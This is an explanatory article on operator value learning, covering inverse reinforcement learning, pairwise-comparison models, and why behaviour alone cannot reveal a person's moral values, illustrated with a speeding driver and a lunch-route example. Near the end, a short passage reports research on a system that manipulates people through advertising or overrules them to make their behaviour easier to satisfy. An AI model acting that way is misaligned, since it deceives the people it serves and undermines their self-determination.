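# Operator value learning: how AI systems can learn people's moral values, as distinct from modelling their behaviour

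## What it means to learn a person's moral values

Operator value learning is the attempt to have an AI system learn what the people it serves believe is right and wrong. The operator here is the person or group whose values the system should learn and act on, though some AI companies use the word for a business that deploys a model. Moral values are a person's standards of right, wrong and moral importance. They do not include tastes, such as liking window seats, or personal interests, such as wanting a pay rise.

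Learning a person's moral values is a problem in value alignment, the branch of AI research that tries to make systems act according to human values. Writing those values into a system by hand looks hopeless outside narrow tasks, because people cannot set down everything they care about in a form a machine can use. The alternative is to let the system learn from evidence about people, such as what they do and what they say when asked.

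The term "operator value learning" comes from the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a catalogue of research topics that Richard Mallah wrote for a conference that January. Another of its topics, "operator modeling", means building a model of the whole person that is good enough for a system to extract the person's preferences from it and keep refining them. Mallah thought this might take a detailed psychological model, and that building one might be much harder than training a system to do engineering. Operator value learning is similar, he wrote, but concerns "the ethical or moral values of people rather than their broader dynamics". He did not define "broader dynamics", but the phrase most naturally means everything else that drives a person, such as habits, tastes, beliefs, skills and mistakes.

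Mallah thought such a learner should keep a probability distribution over what the operators' stated or hinted values might mean, and refine it as evidence comes in. This was partly for safety. A system that believes only its operators know the right objective has reason to treat them carefully, which might remove some of the harmful incentives of a system that is sure of its goal. Mallah also thought the learner should extract people's values in repeated steps, by methods ranging from asking to watching to scanning. Very advanced systems should, in theory, extrapolate from those values to what people would conclude with more knowledge and more time to think.

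In his paragraph on the subject, Mallah switches between "goals", "values", "preferences" and "volition", and he gives no rule for picking out the moral ones.

### Four things to learn about one driver

A driver goes to work past a primary school, where the limit is 30 km/h. She usually does 45 because she likes to be at her desk early, but she thinks that speeding past a school is wrong and would say so if asked. A system that rode along with her for a year could try to learn four different things.

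The system could learn to predict her behaviour, for example that she will probably drive at about 45 at ten past eight tomorrow. It could do this without knowing her reasons, and a good prediction would draw on facts that have no bearing on her values, such as an old speedometer that reads low.

It could learn her preference, meaning how she ranks one option against another, whatever her reasons. On most mornings she ranks arriving early above driving slowly. Unlike the forecast, her preference supports guesses about new situations. For example, if her employer started the day half an hour later, she might well slow down.

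The system could instead learn her moral value, that speeding there is wrong. The speed record gives little or no evidence of this value, but the value makes a large difference to what a helpful system would do. An assistant that served only her preference might tell her which mornings the police aren't watching the road, while one that served her moral value might suggest leaving home ten minutes earlier.

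Someone who believes it is wrong to speed past a school could be mistaken, as could a neighbour who thinks it is fine because he is a good driver. A system that recorded the neighbour's view accurately would have learned his moral value, but that value would still be a bad guide to driving past schools. Philosophers distinguish two senses of the word "morality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, the descriptive sense covers the codes of conduct that a society puts forward or that a person accepts for herself, and the normative sense covers the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. Barrett (2026) notes in *Morality* that cognitive scientists mostly study the descriptive sense. Operator value learning also aims to learn morality in this sense. Accepting a description of someone else's morality does not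 commit anyone to acting on it, so whether a system should act on what it has learned is a separate decision.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) draws a related distinction between the technical task of encoding values in a machine and the normative task of choosing which values to encode. He would look for principles that people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept, rather than wait for the discovery of true moral principles, since many people would disagree even with a well-founded moral theory. He also considers preferences alone a poor guide, because the preferences that people reveal by their behaviour can be irrational, malicious or based on false information, and people who live with poverty or discrimination may have lowered their hopes to avoid disappointment. The driver's preference differs from these because it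 is sane and well informed, yet she condemns it herself.

### What makes a value moral

To learn a person's moral values, a system needs a way to distinguish them from the person's other motives. Philosophers worked on this distinction for about four decades from the early 1950s, and Stich (2019) reviews their proposals in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*. R. M. Hare held that moral rules are universalizable, which means that they contain no names and bind everyone in the same position. If it is wrong for one driver to speed past a school, it is wrong for any driver in the same position. Alan Gewirth held that moral obligations are categorical, which means that people can't escape them by pointing to their own interests. Wanting to get to work early doesn't excuse the speeding. Others tied morality to blame, either reproach from neighbours or the wrongdoer's own guilt. William Frankena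 thought a moral code should take account of how actions affect other people, considered from their point of view rather than in terms of one's own interests.

The driver's view of speeding could pass all of these, but it is harder to reconcile with another of Hare's proposals, that moral judgments are prescriptive. For Hare, accepting that one ought to do something commits a person to doing it when the occasion arises. On a strict reading, someone who speeds every morning does not really hold the judgment she professes. Her conduct would then be good evidence of her moral values for a machine that learns by watching. But Alasdair MacIntyre replied that many moral judgments are neither universalizable nor prescriptive, and if he was right, a year of speed readings may not show what she thinks she ought to do. Stich judges that none of the proposed marks came close to consensus, and that the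 debate faded in the 1990s mainly because promising new arguments had run out.

By then the psychologist Elliot Turiel had turned two of the marks into a test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes. The experimenter tells a short story about a misdeed and asks whether the act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in other places and at other times. Someone who answers yes throughout is treating the misdeed as moral, while answering no means treating it as a breach of convention. For the driver, the questions would be whether speeding past the school would still be wrong if the council took down the sign, or in a country with no limit near schools. Americans treat driving on the left as a matter of convention, since they think it wrong at home but acceptable in Britain. By their fourth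 birthday, most children in these studies gave different answers about hitting another child than about chewing gum in class.

The test ran into difficulty outside American schoolyards. Richard Shweder and his colleagues presented stories to residents of a temple neighbourhood in Bhubaneswar, India, and to people in Chicago. In one, an eldest son has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. The Americans saw nothing wrong with this, while the Indian participants considered it a serious moral offence. Turiel's group replied that the two sides differed about facts, because the Indian participants believed the son's meal would prevent his father's soul from reaching salvation. Jonathan Haidt then studied responses to shocking but harmless acts and asked people directly whether anyone was hurt. Participants in Recife, Brazil, were more likely than those in Philadelphia to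 treat such acts as moral wrongs, and social class made a bigger difference than city. Later experiments with more serious wrongs, such as whipping and slavery, contradicted Turiel's pattern, though other researchers dispute their methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether the test identifies moral judgments, and Barrett reports that the boundaries of the moral remain unresolved in 2026.

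Turiel's reply about the chicken dinner illustrates how two people can share a value, such as not harming one's father, and still condemn different acts because they believe different things about the world. A learner that records only their verdicts will wrongly attribute the difference to their morals.

Researchers can work around the missing definition by asking people which of their views are moral. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews research that asks participants how far their feelings on an issue connect to their core moral beliefs, usually on a five-point scale. This method assumes that people can report this about themselves. In a pooled analysis of 21 issues, the strength of moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with seeing one's position as objectively true and at 0.44 with seeing it as universally applicable, both of which philosophers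 have treated as marks of moral values. These correlations are strong for psychology but leave most of the variation unexplained. A designer who kept only the values that a person thinks binding on everyone would therefore discard some that the person calls moral. Self-report avoids that error, but it requires someone to ask, and a system that learns from recorded behaviour has no one to ask.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

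Most attempts to learn values from behaviour build on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each state or action, and the system works out how to collect the most reward. In IRL, the system instead observes behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it.

For this it needs an assumption about how reward leads to behaviour. Early versions assumed that the person acts optimally. People do not, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) recounts how the field soon moved to a "noisily rational" model, in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes slip. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard form, known as Boltzmann rationality:

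P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / sum of exp(β × Q(b)) over every available action b

Here Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best action.

Suppose the driver can either speed or slow down. Being early is worth 3 points to her, and her unease about speeding subtracts 2, so speeding has a value of 1 and slowing down a value of 0. With β at 1, the chance that she speeds is e/(e + 1), or about 73%. With β at 5, it rises above 99%.

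IRL runs this calculation backwards, or "inverts" the behavioural model, in the terms of *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024). An observer who saw her speed on 73 mornings out of 100, and assumed β was 1, would take the natural logarithm of 73/27 and conclude that speeding is worth about 1 point more to her than slowing down. That is correct, but the inferred reward is her personal gain minus the moral cost, and the aim of operator value learning is to learn the moral part. Another driver, who values being early at 1 point and doesn't care about the school, would produce the same record. This is one of several limits on what behaviour can reveal, and they become more severe when the observer must also work out how rational she is.

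The same model can supply the distribution that Mallah asked for. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the Bayesian version, in which the learner starts with probabilities over possible reward functions and revises them with each observation. One hypothesis might be that the driver does not care about the school, so speeding is worth 2 points more to her than slowing down. The other might be that she cares enough to make the two options worth the same. The learner initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%, and β is 1. One morning she slows down. An indifferent driver would do that 12% of the time and a concerned one 50% of the time, so the probability that she cares rises to about 81%. The next morning she speeds, and it falls to about 70%.

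A wrong β can ruin this inference. If the learner had set β to 5, it would have put the probability that she cares at 99.99% after that first slow morning, even though she may only have been stuck behind a bus. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports, from both theory and experiments, that overestimating β is particularly harmful to the inferred reward and that estimating β from the data helps.

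### Scoring choices between pairs

The other basic tool starts from questions. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two options and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score, u, and makes the chance of each choice depend on the difference between the scores:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)))

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this formula is the noisily rational model with two options and β set to 1. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a model learns from their choices to score answers, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. Some versions allow for carelessness by assuming that people follow the formula 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random.

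Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose an interviewer asks 100 parents which of two acts is morally worse. Ninety say that speeding past a school is worse than speeding on an empty motorway, which puts the first act's score higher by the natural logarithm of 90/10, or 2.20. Sixty say that speeding on an empty motorway is worse than parking across two spaces, a gap of 0.41. With parking fixed at 0, speeding on the motorway scores 0.41 and speeding past the school scores 2.61. The model can then predict that about 93% of the parents would call speeding past the school worse than bad parking, though nobody has been asked to compare the two. If the true figure were 70%, a single score per act would be too simple to describe what these parents think.

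These data are about morality, unlike the record of the driver's mornings, but only because of how the question was worded. If the interviewer had asked which act the parents would rather commit on a busy day, the same arithmetic would have produced scores for their preferences. The scores are also only relative, since adding 5 to each of them changes no prediction. They show which act people think is worse, but not whether people think either act is wrong.

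### What alignment researchers mean by "values"

Much published work doesn't make clear which kind of question the data answer. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this happens in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four highly cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback. They ranked the 576 by citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two team members read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it, such as whether it defines values and whether it treats them as preferences or as principles.

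They found that 79% of the 94 papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values. 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% based values on principles. 91% did not name a particular group of people whose values the system should follow. Only 29 papers reported how many people had supplied judgments, and that number was usually below 100.

The first of these figures is less reliable than it looks. The readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa can understate agreement when nearly all papers get the same answer, but an alternative measure that allows for this was still a modest 0.50. Agreement was somewhat better on the question about preferences and principles, with a kappa of 0.47. The readers agreed 51% of the time on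 whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53% of papers treat them as fixed deserves little weight. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but the rows of their table average about 70%. They discussed some of their disagreements and left others unresolved, which may explain the gap. They also acknowledge that the sample is small and that the questions are hard to reduce to two or three answers.

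All four starting papers deal with learning from human preferences or feedback, so papers that cite them are more likely than most to treat values as preferences. The 82% figure therefore describes that line of research better than it describes alignment as a whole.

A separate review supports this. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) examined 172 papers from a different database and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Only one person coded the papers, and the definitions were of "value alignment", not "values". But the missing definitions are more telling because the team had tried to select papers that at least attempted one.

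## Inferring values from flawed behaviour

People often act against their own wishes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system could predict this person's behaviour very well and still get their values wrong. The noisily rational model would probably make this mistake, because it treats lapses as random and would therefore infer from daily smoking that the person wants to smoke. Evans and colleagues tried to model the errors alongside the preferences, so that a system could allow for the errors and work out what the person actually wanted.

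### Temptation on the way to lunch

Their test case is a small grid of streets with two branches of a doughnut shop, a noodle shop and a vegetarian café. A simulated person walks to lunch, and the system has to infer from her route what she likes to eat. She can go wrong in two ways. She may have false beliefs, for example that the noodle shop is open when it has closed. She may also discount hyperbolically, which means that she marks down delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gently:

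value now = u / (1 + k × d)

Here u is the reward, d is the delay before it arrives, and k is how strongly she discounts delayed rewards. With k at 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so she would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so she would rather wait the extra day. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

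The same reversal can happen at lunch. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 points when she eats it and −4 one step later, when she regrets it, while a meal at the café is worth nothing at first and 6 points one step later. The café is better overall, by 6 points to 2. The doughnut shop is three steps from her starting point and the café five, so with k at 1 the doughnut is worth 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.70 and the café 6/7 = 0.86, and she sets off for the café. Her route passes the doughnut shop. At its door, the doughnut is worth 6 − 4/2 = 4 and the café, still two steps away, is worth 6/4 = 1.5, so she goes in for the doughnut.

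Evans and colleagues call a person Naive if she fails to foresee that she will give in when she passes the shop. A Sophisticated person foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The system compares many hypothetical people. They differ in how much they like each restaurant, what they believe about which ones are open, how strongly they discount, how much random noise affects their choices, and whether they are Naive, Sophisticated or non-discounting. The system starts by treating all values of these traits within set ranges as equally likely, then updates on the observed route by Bayes' rule, as the learner did with its two hypotheses about the driver.

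If someone heads for the café but ends up eating doughnuts, the system infers that she either chooses almost at random or is Naive. If she is Naive, she must prefer the café to the doughnut shop, since she set off for it, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnuts. If someone takes a long detour to the café, she may have been avoiding temptation, or heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

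In another example she eats doughnuts twice and takes the detour to the café once. A system that doesn't model temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and attributes the café lunch to chance. The system that models temptation gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café.

The walker is fictional, so the system's inferences can't be checked against her real preferences. Evans and colleagues instead compared them with people's inferences, reasoning that people are good at working out what others want in familiar settings. They told 120 people that the walker knew which restaurants were open, and showed them earlier lunches suggesting that she liked the café. When these people saw the doughnut lunch or the detour, they gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people, without this background, wrote their own explanations. Their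 three most common kinds of explanation for each route were also the three that the system rated most probable. A final 50 people saw the three lunches together, and 54% thought that she preferred the café.

That last figure is weak support. The paper gives it a margin of error of 7 percentage points, a range that includes an even split, and if each person gave a single yes-or-no answer, the margin should be nearer 14. The matching explanations are better evidence, but they show that the system's assumptions about what counts as a mistake match people's, and those assumptions could be wrong. Evans and colleagues list finding a different standard to test against as a priority.

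### One behaviour, many explanations

Evans and colleagues told their system in advance which kinds of error to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a system could learn without such help. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of her biases and mistakes:

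π = p(R)

Her policy, π, is what she would do in every situation. An observer has to infer p and R from π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π perfectly, so any remaining uncertainty about p and R cannot come from a lack of data.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the driver passing the school speeds every morning. She can either speed or slow down, and at least three planner-reward pairs explain what she does.

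| Hypothesis | How she chooses | Reward for speeding | Reward for slowing down | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Help her to drive fast |
| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Stop her from speeding |
| Habit | Speeds whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Nothing makes a difference to her |

Observations from another year of mornings would fit all three hypotheses equally well, and watching her in other situations would not help either. If she slows down whenever she sees a police van, we can add a reward of 2 for slowing down near police vans to the rational hypothesis, add a reward of −2 to the anti-rational one, and change the habit to "speed unless there is a van". The three hypotheses make the same predictions in every situation and differ only in what they imply would be good for her.

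Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the system does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists routinely face a milder version of this problem, since many theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that explains the driver's behaviour can also generate it, by running the planner on the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour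 itself. The three pairs in the table add only a few lines of code to a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

The true explanation is probably longer. For example, the driver may think speeding past a school is wrong but also want to be early, and give in to the second motive when she is running late. Describing her biases fully would take a lot of numerical detail. In one experiment, people were willing to pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and a complete planner would have to specify why this effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which decisions are irrational, and people even disagree with their own earlier answers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a sensible explanation contains information that the behaviour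 does not.

They offer this last step as a conjecture and argue for it informally, but the case against simplicity does not depend on it. Any true planner and reward have a mirror image, in which the person wants the exact opposite and pursues it perfectly badly. The mirror image predicts the same behaviour and needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so a preference for simplicity can't separate what someone wants from what they most want to avoid. This argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is very short. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem either.

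### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Nobody would take the anti-rational hypothesis about the driver seriously, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasons for dismissing it come from outside the data. They call these reasons normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes others make, and they often agree, so they must share such assumptions.

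Some of these assumptions are easy to miss because they seem so natural. In the noisily rational formula, the choice probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the value of each action. A driver with a β of 1 who values speeding 1 point more than slowing down will speed 73% of the time, and so will a driver with a β of −1 who values speeding 1 point less than slowing down. Standard methods rule out the second explanation of this behaviour by requiring β to be positive, which is a normative assumption, although an uncontroversial one.

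The assumption behind the restaurant model is more open to dispute. Evans and colleagues treat the plan the walker makes at home as her real preference and her change of mind at the shop door as an error. Someone else might say that her real preference is for doughnuts and that her plans to eat at the café are wishful thinking. Similarly, a designer who accepted Hare's view that people act on the moral judgments they sincerely hold would say that the driver's speeding expresses her values, while one who believed in weakness of will would call it a lapse from them. The two designers could agree on every fact about her driving and still build systems that attributed opposite moral values to her. Armstrong later collected normative assumptions into a larger programme for working out what a person would want on reflection.

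### Learning the errors from data

Another reply is to let the system learn people's biases, so that nobody has to list them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on twelve simulated people moving around randomly generated grids. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Half of the twelve also made random errors. The system used a neural network to model how people planned, and had to learn both this model and the rewards from 8,000 examples of behaviour.

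Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues still had to make assumptions about how people plan. In both versions of their method, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one version, they also gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 examples, so that it could learn how the person plans before inferring the rewards for the other 1,000. In the other version, they used no true rewards. They started with a network trained to plan perfectly and adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour, which amounts to assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

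They scored each method by planning with the inferred reward and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this achieved. Averaged over the twelve simulated people, the results were:

| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume noisily rational planning | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from examples with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
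| Learn the planner with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The bottom row is what Armstrong and Mindermann would predict. The system without a starting point was also the best at predicting behaviour. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it correctly predicted 72.4% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from near-perfect planning. Its reward score was 2.6% for each of the twelve simulated people, which suggests that the network explained all of the behaviour through the planner and learned almost nothing about the reward, much like the habit hypothesis about the driver. Accurate predictions of behaviour are therefore not evidence that a system has learned what someone wants.

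Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about their own method because its neural network planned inaccurately. When they replaced the network with an exact calculation, the score for a person who plans perfectly rose from about 87% to 98.1%. But for a noisily rational person, the exact calculation scored only 8.7%, while both learned versions scored over 90%. Better networks should reduce the inaccuracy, but the method will still need a starting assumption.

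Neither starting assumption seems likely to carry over to moral values. Supplying true rewards for thousands of examples would require already knowing what the person thinks is right in those cases. The assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want is reasonable for finding a route through a grid, but many people think they fall well short of their own moral standards. People's weaknesses may also vary from one area of life to another, so the driver might be careless about speed limits but scrupulous about money.

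### Looking beyond behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that it may help to examine a person's internal reasoning. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and calls, which means matching his bet and comparing cards. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that she is behind. These two motives correspond to exactly opposite reward functions. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad.

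This works only if the labels in the code are accurate. Human brains have no labels, so researchers would first have to establish which brain activity represents a goal and which represents a belief. Armstrong and Mindermann leave that problem open.

Asking people about their values is easier than inferring them from what people do. But speech is formally just another kind of behaviour, and a driver with a sufficiently perverse planner could say "speeding past a school is wrong" while believing the opposite. To learn from her answer, a system has to assume that she mostly means what she says and knows her own mind. That is a normative assumption too, but most people would accept it more readily than a theory about which of her driving habits are lapses. It can still fail, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of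 the questions.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Even with good assumptions, no model of a person will be exactly right. That would not matter much if small errors in the model caused only small errors in the inferred reward. Improving the model would then steadily improve the result.

A person's errors can help an observer learn what she values. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe someone choosing between two prizes with a hole nearby. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever prize she prefers, so an observer learns nothing about her preference. An over-optimistic person risks the hole and heads for the prize she prefers, so an observer who knows she is over-optimistic can learn more from her than from the rational person. Errors become a problem when the observer is wrong about how the person errs.

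Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found reasons for both worry and hope. They proved that in any task with continuous actions, such as steering, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts and whose inferred reward is nevertheless badly wrong. To construct this person they had to distort her behaviour at precisely the actions that the observer happened to record, which they think is unlikely in practice. They then proved that, under certain conditions, the average error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model:

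average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The constant c is larger when the data more clearly favour one reward. The main condition is roughly that once an option becomes less attractive as the reward changes, it cannot become more attractive again as the reward changes further in the same direction. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that violate this condition.

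Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to crash because they misjudged gravity, and the observer had to infer where the landing pad was. Its estimate steadily improved as the researchers made its model of the players more realistic. This is encouraging, but the unknown "reward" was a single number between 0 and 1, and the researchers knew the answer because they had placed the pad. A person's moral values are much harder to reduce to a number that someone can check.

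Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They object to measuring errors by the numerical distance between two reward functions, because a reward function with tiny values and its exact opposite are numerically close even though they reward opposite behaviour. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two reward functions rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. They proved that no standard method can guarantee an error below 0.5 on this measure, which they describe as very large, if the model is even slightly wrong about either the person's discount rate or how actions lead to outcomes.

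A small error in the assumed discount rate can badly distort the values an observer infers. Suppose a reward function gives someone 990 points for entering a certain street and takes away 1,000 when she leaves it one step later. If she values the next step at 99% of the present one, the penalty is worth exactly 990 points when she enters, so the two cancel out and don't affect her behaviour. An observer who assumes this rate can therefore add both to her inferred reward without making its predictions any worse. But if she actually values the next step at 98%, the penalty is worth only 980 points, and the street appears to offer a bonus of 10. With larger rewards and penalties, the false bonus could be arbitrarily large.

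Hong and colleagues had reached the opposite result for the same bias, with a bound that shrinks as the error in the discount rate shrinks. They did so by capping the size of rewards and assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, which rules out tricks like this one. Their bound is also very loose. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and discount rates of 98% and 99%, it allows a model error of 200 on a logarithmic scale, which is no real constraint.

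Skalse and Abate's results describe the worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller. They acknowledge that some of these results might not hold if strange reward functions are ruled out in advance, provided that the true one is not excluded. This is easier to do for the position of a landing pad than for someone's values. They also confirm that an error in β is harmless if the observer knows the person's behaviour exactly, because it only rescales the rewards. With limited data, the error can still mislead the learner, as it did when the learner became almost certain about the driver after a single slow morning.

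People may also be learning what they like as they go. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who tries different kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers most. An observer that knows only that her choices get better over time can eventually identify her best option by assuming it is whatever she chose last. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that such an observer can't reliably learn how much she likes each of the alternatives. It can learn this if it also knows that she follows the noisily rational formula and that her estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. How strongly someone values the alternatives matters a great deal for moral values, because an observer could know that she usually puts honesty first without knowing how much harm she would accept for the sake of it.

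### Beliefs and preferences together

Economists have worked on a similar problem, called dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review both fields and find that they have arrived at nearly the same formulas. Neither field can determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount rate together from behaviour alone.

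This is partly because behaviour reveals fewer numbers than the observer has to infer. With two situations and two actions, an observer can learn two numbers, which are how often the person takes a given action in each situation. Her discount rate, rewards and beliefs come to eleven numbers by Rawat and Rust's formula. Rawat and Rust also point out that, whatever she believes about the future, an observer can fit her behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often she takes it. For the driver who speeds on 73 mornings out of 100, this gives −0.31 for speeding and −1.31 for slowing down. But this reward includes the effects of her present circumstances, so it may give the wrong prediction if the council installs a speed bump.

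Researchers deal with this by fixing some of the unknowns. Economists often assume that people's beliefs about what will happen are correct, which lets them estimate people's rewards. This assumption would rule out the walker who thinks that the noodle shop is open. When the reward is obvious, researchers can assume the reward and estimate the beliefs instead. In one study of professional tennis players, they assumed that the players wanted to win and used this to infer their beliefs about where to serve. Other researchers assume that they know the reward for one action in every situation. In a study of people reading serial fiction, for example, they set the reward for giving up on the story at zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the model may fit the data perfectly and still get the rewards wrong.

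Observing someone in two environments where the same actions have different effects can also help. If the person chooses near-rationally, as is usually assumed, this can determine their rewards up to a constant. Some predictions about new situations also hold for every reward function that fits the data, so a researcher may not need to find the right one. But Rawat and Rust describe no general method that learns both beliefs and rewards from behaviour without outside assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that there can't be one.

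### Letting the person help

So far the person has done nothing to help the observer. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. This gives the robot a reason to learn the reward and the human a reason to teach it. For example, the driver might slow down very obviously outside the school, even on a Sunday when no children are around, to show her car's assistant that the place matters to her.

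This formalises Mallah's suggestion that a system should treat its operators carefully because only they know the right objective. The robot still needs a planner to interpret what the human does. If it expects a skilled teacher and gets a clumsy one, it will draw the wrong conclusions.

A robot's actions can also change the behaviour it is trying to learn from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they love the product. In a simple model, they show that a system can gain by pushing a person to behave as if she wanted something easy to provide, even if it assigns a very low probability to her wanting it. If she is not fully rational, it can also gain by making decisions for her. They note that their model does not account for ideas such as self-determination. Many people would consider it morally wrong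 to manipulate or overrule them, so a system that had learned their values properly would have to include this objection in the reward itself.

### What a perfect reward would leave out

If all of these problems were solved and a system recovered the driver's reward function exactly, it would find that speeding past the school is worth 1 point more to her than slowing down. If speeding on an empty motorway saves her the same amount of time and is worth 3 points, the system can conclude that something about the school makes speeding there worth 2 points less to her. This might be her belief that speeding there is wrong, but it could equally be a fear of fines, of damaging her car or of other parents recognising her. More observations could rule out some of these, for example if she drives the same way whether or not police are about. But to choose those observations, someone would have to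 know which motives count as moral, and the reward function doesn't identify them. A designer could give each moral value its own component of the reward, but would then have to name the values in advance.

Larger systems have the same limitation. Rawat and Rust describe how inverse reinforcement learning, applied to 110 million Google Maps trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The learned reward reflects how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, but it does not distinguish a driver who avoids a dangerous junction to protect herself from one who avoids it to protect cyclists.

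The difference between moral values and other preferences matters even in the restaurant world, where the preferences are for food. Someone might choose the vegetarian café because she likes the cooking, wants to protect her health or thinks it is wrong to kill animals. In each case the system could correctly infer that she values the café at 6 points. If the café closed and an assistant had to choose another restaurant for her, a good steakhouse might suit her in the first case but would be a serious mistake in the last.

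## Learning named values from actions: a cooking game and a firefighting simulation

A reward function inferred from someone's behaviour mixes their moral values with everything else they want. Two recent projects try to separate the values by deciding in advance where to look for them. One uses a game in which players can help someone else only by giving away an onion. The other starts from a list of named values and learns a separate reward function for each.

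### Sharing onions

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, asked whether an AI system could learn a community's values by watching its members, much as a child does. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Earlier research had described Latinos in the US as more collectivist on average, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to be more altruistic, meaning more willing to make sacrifices to help others.

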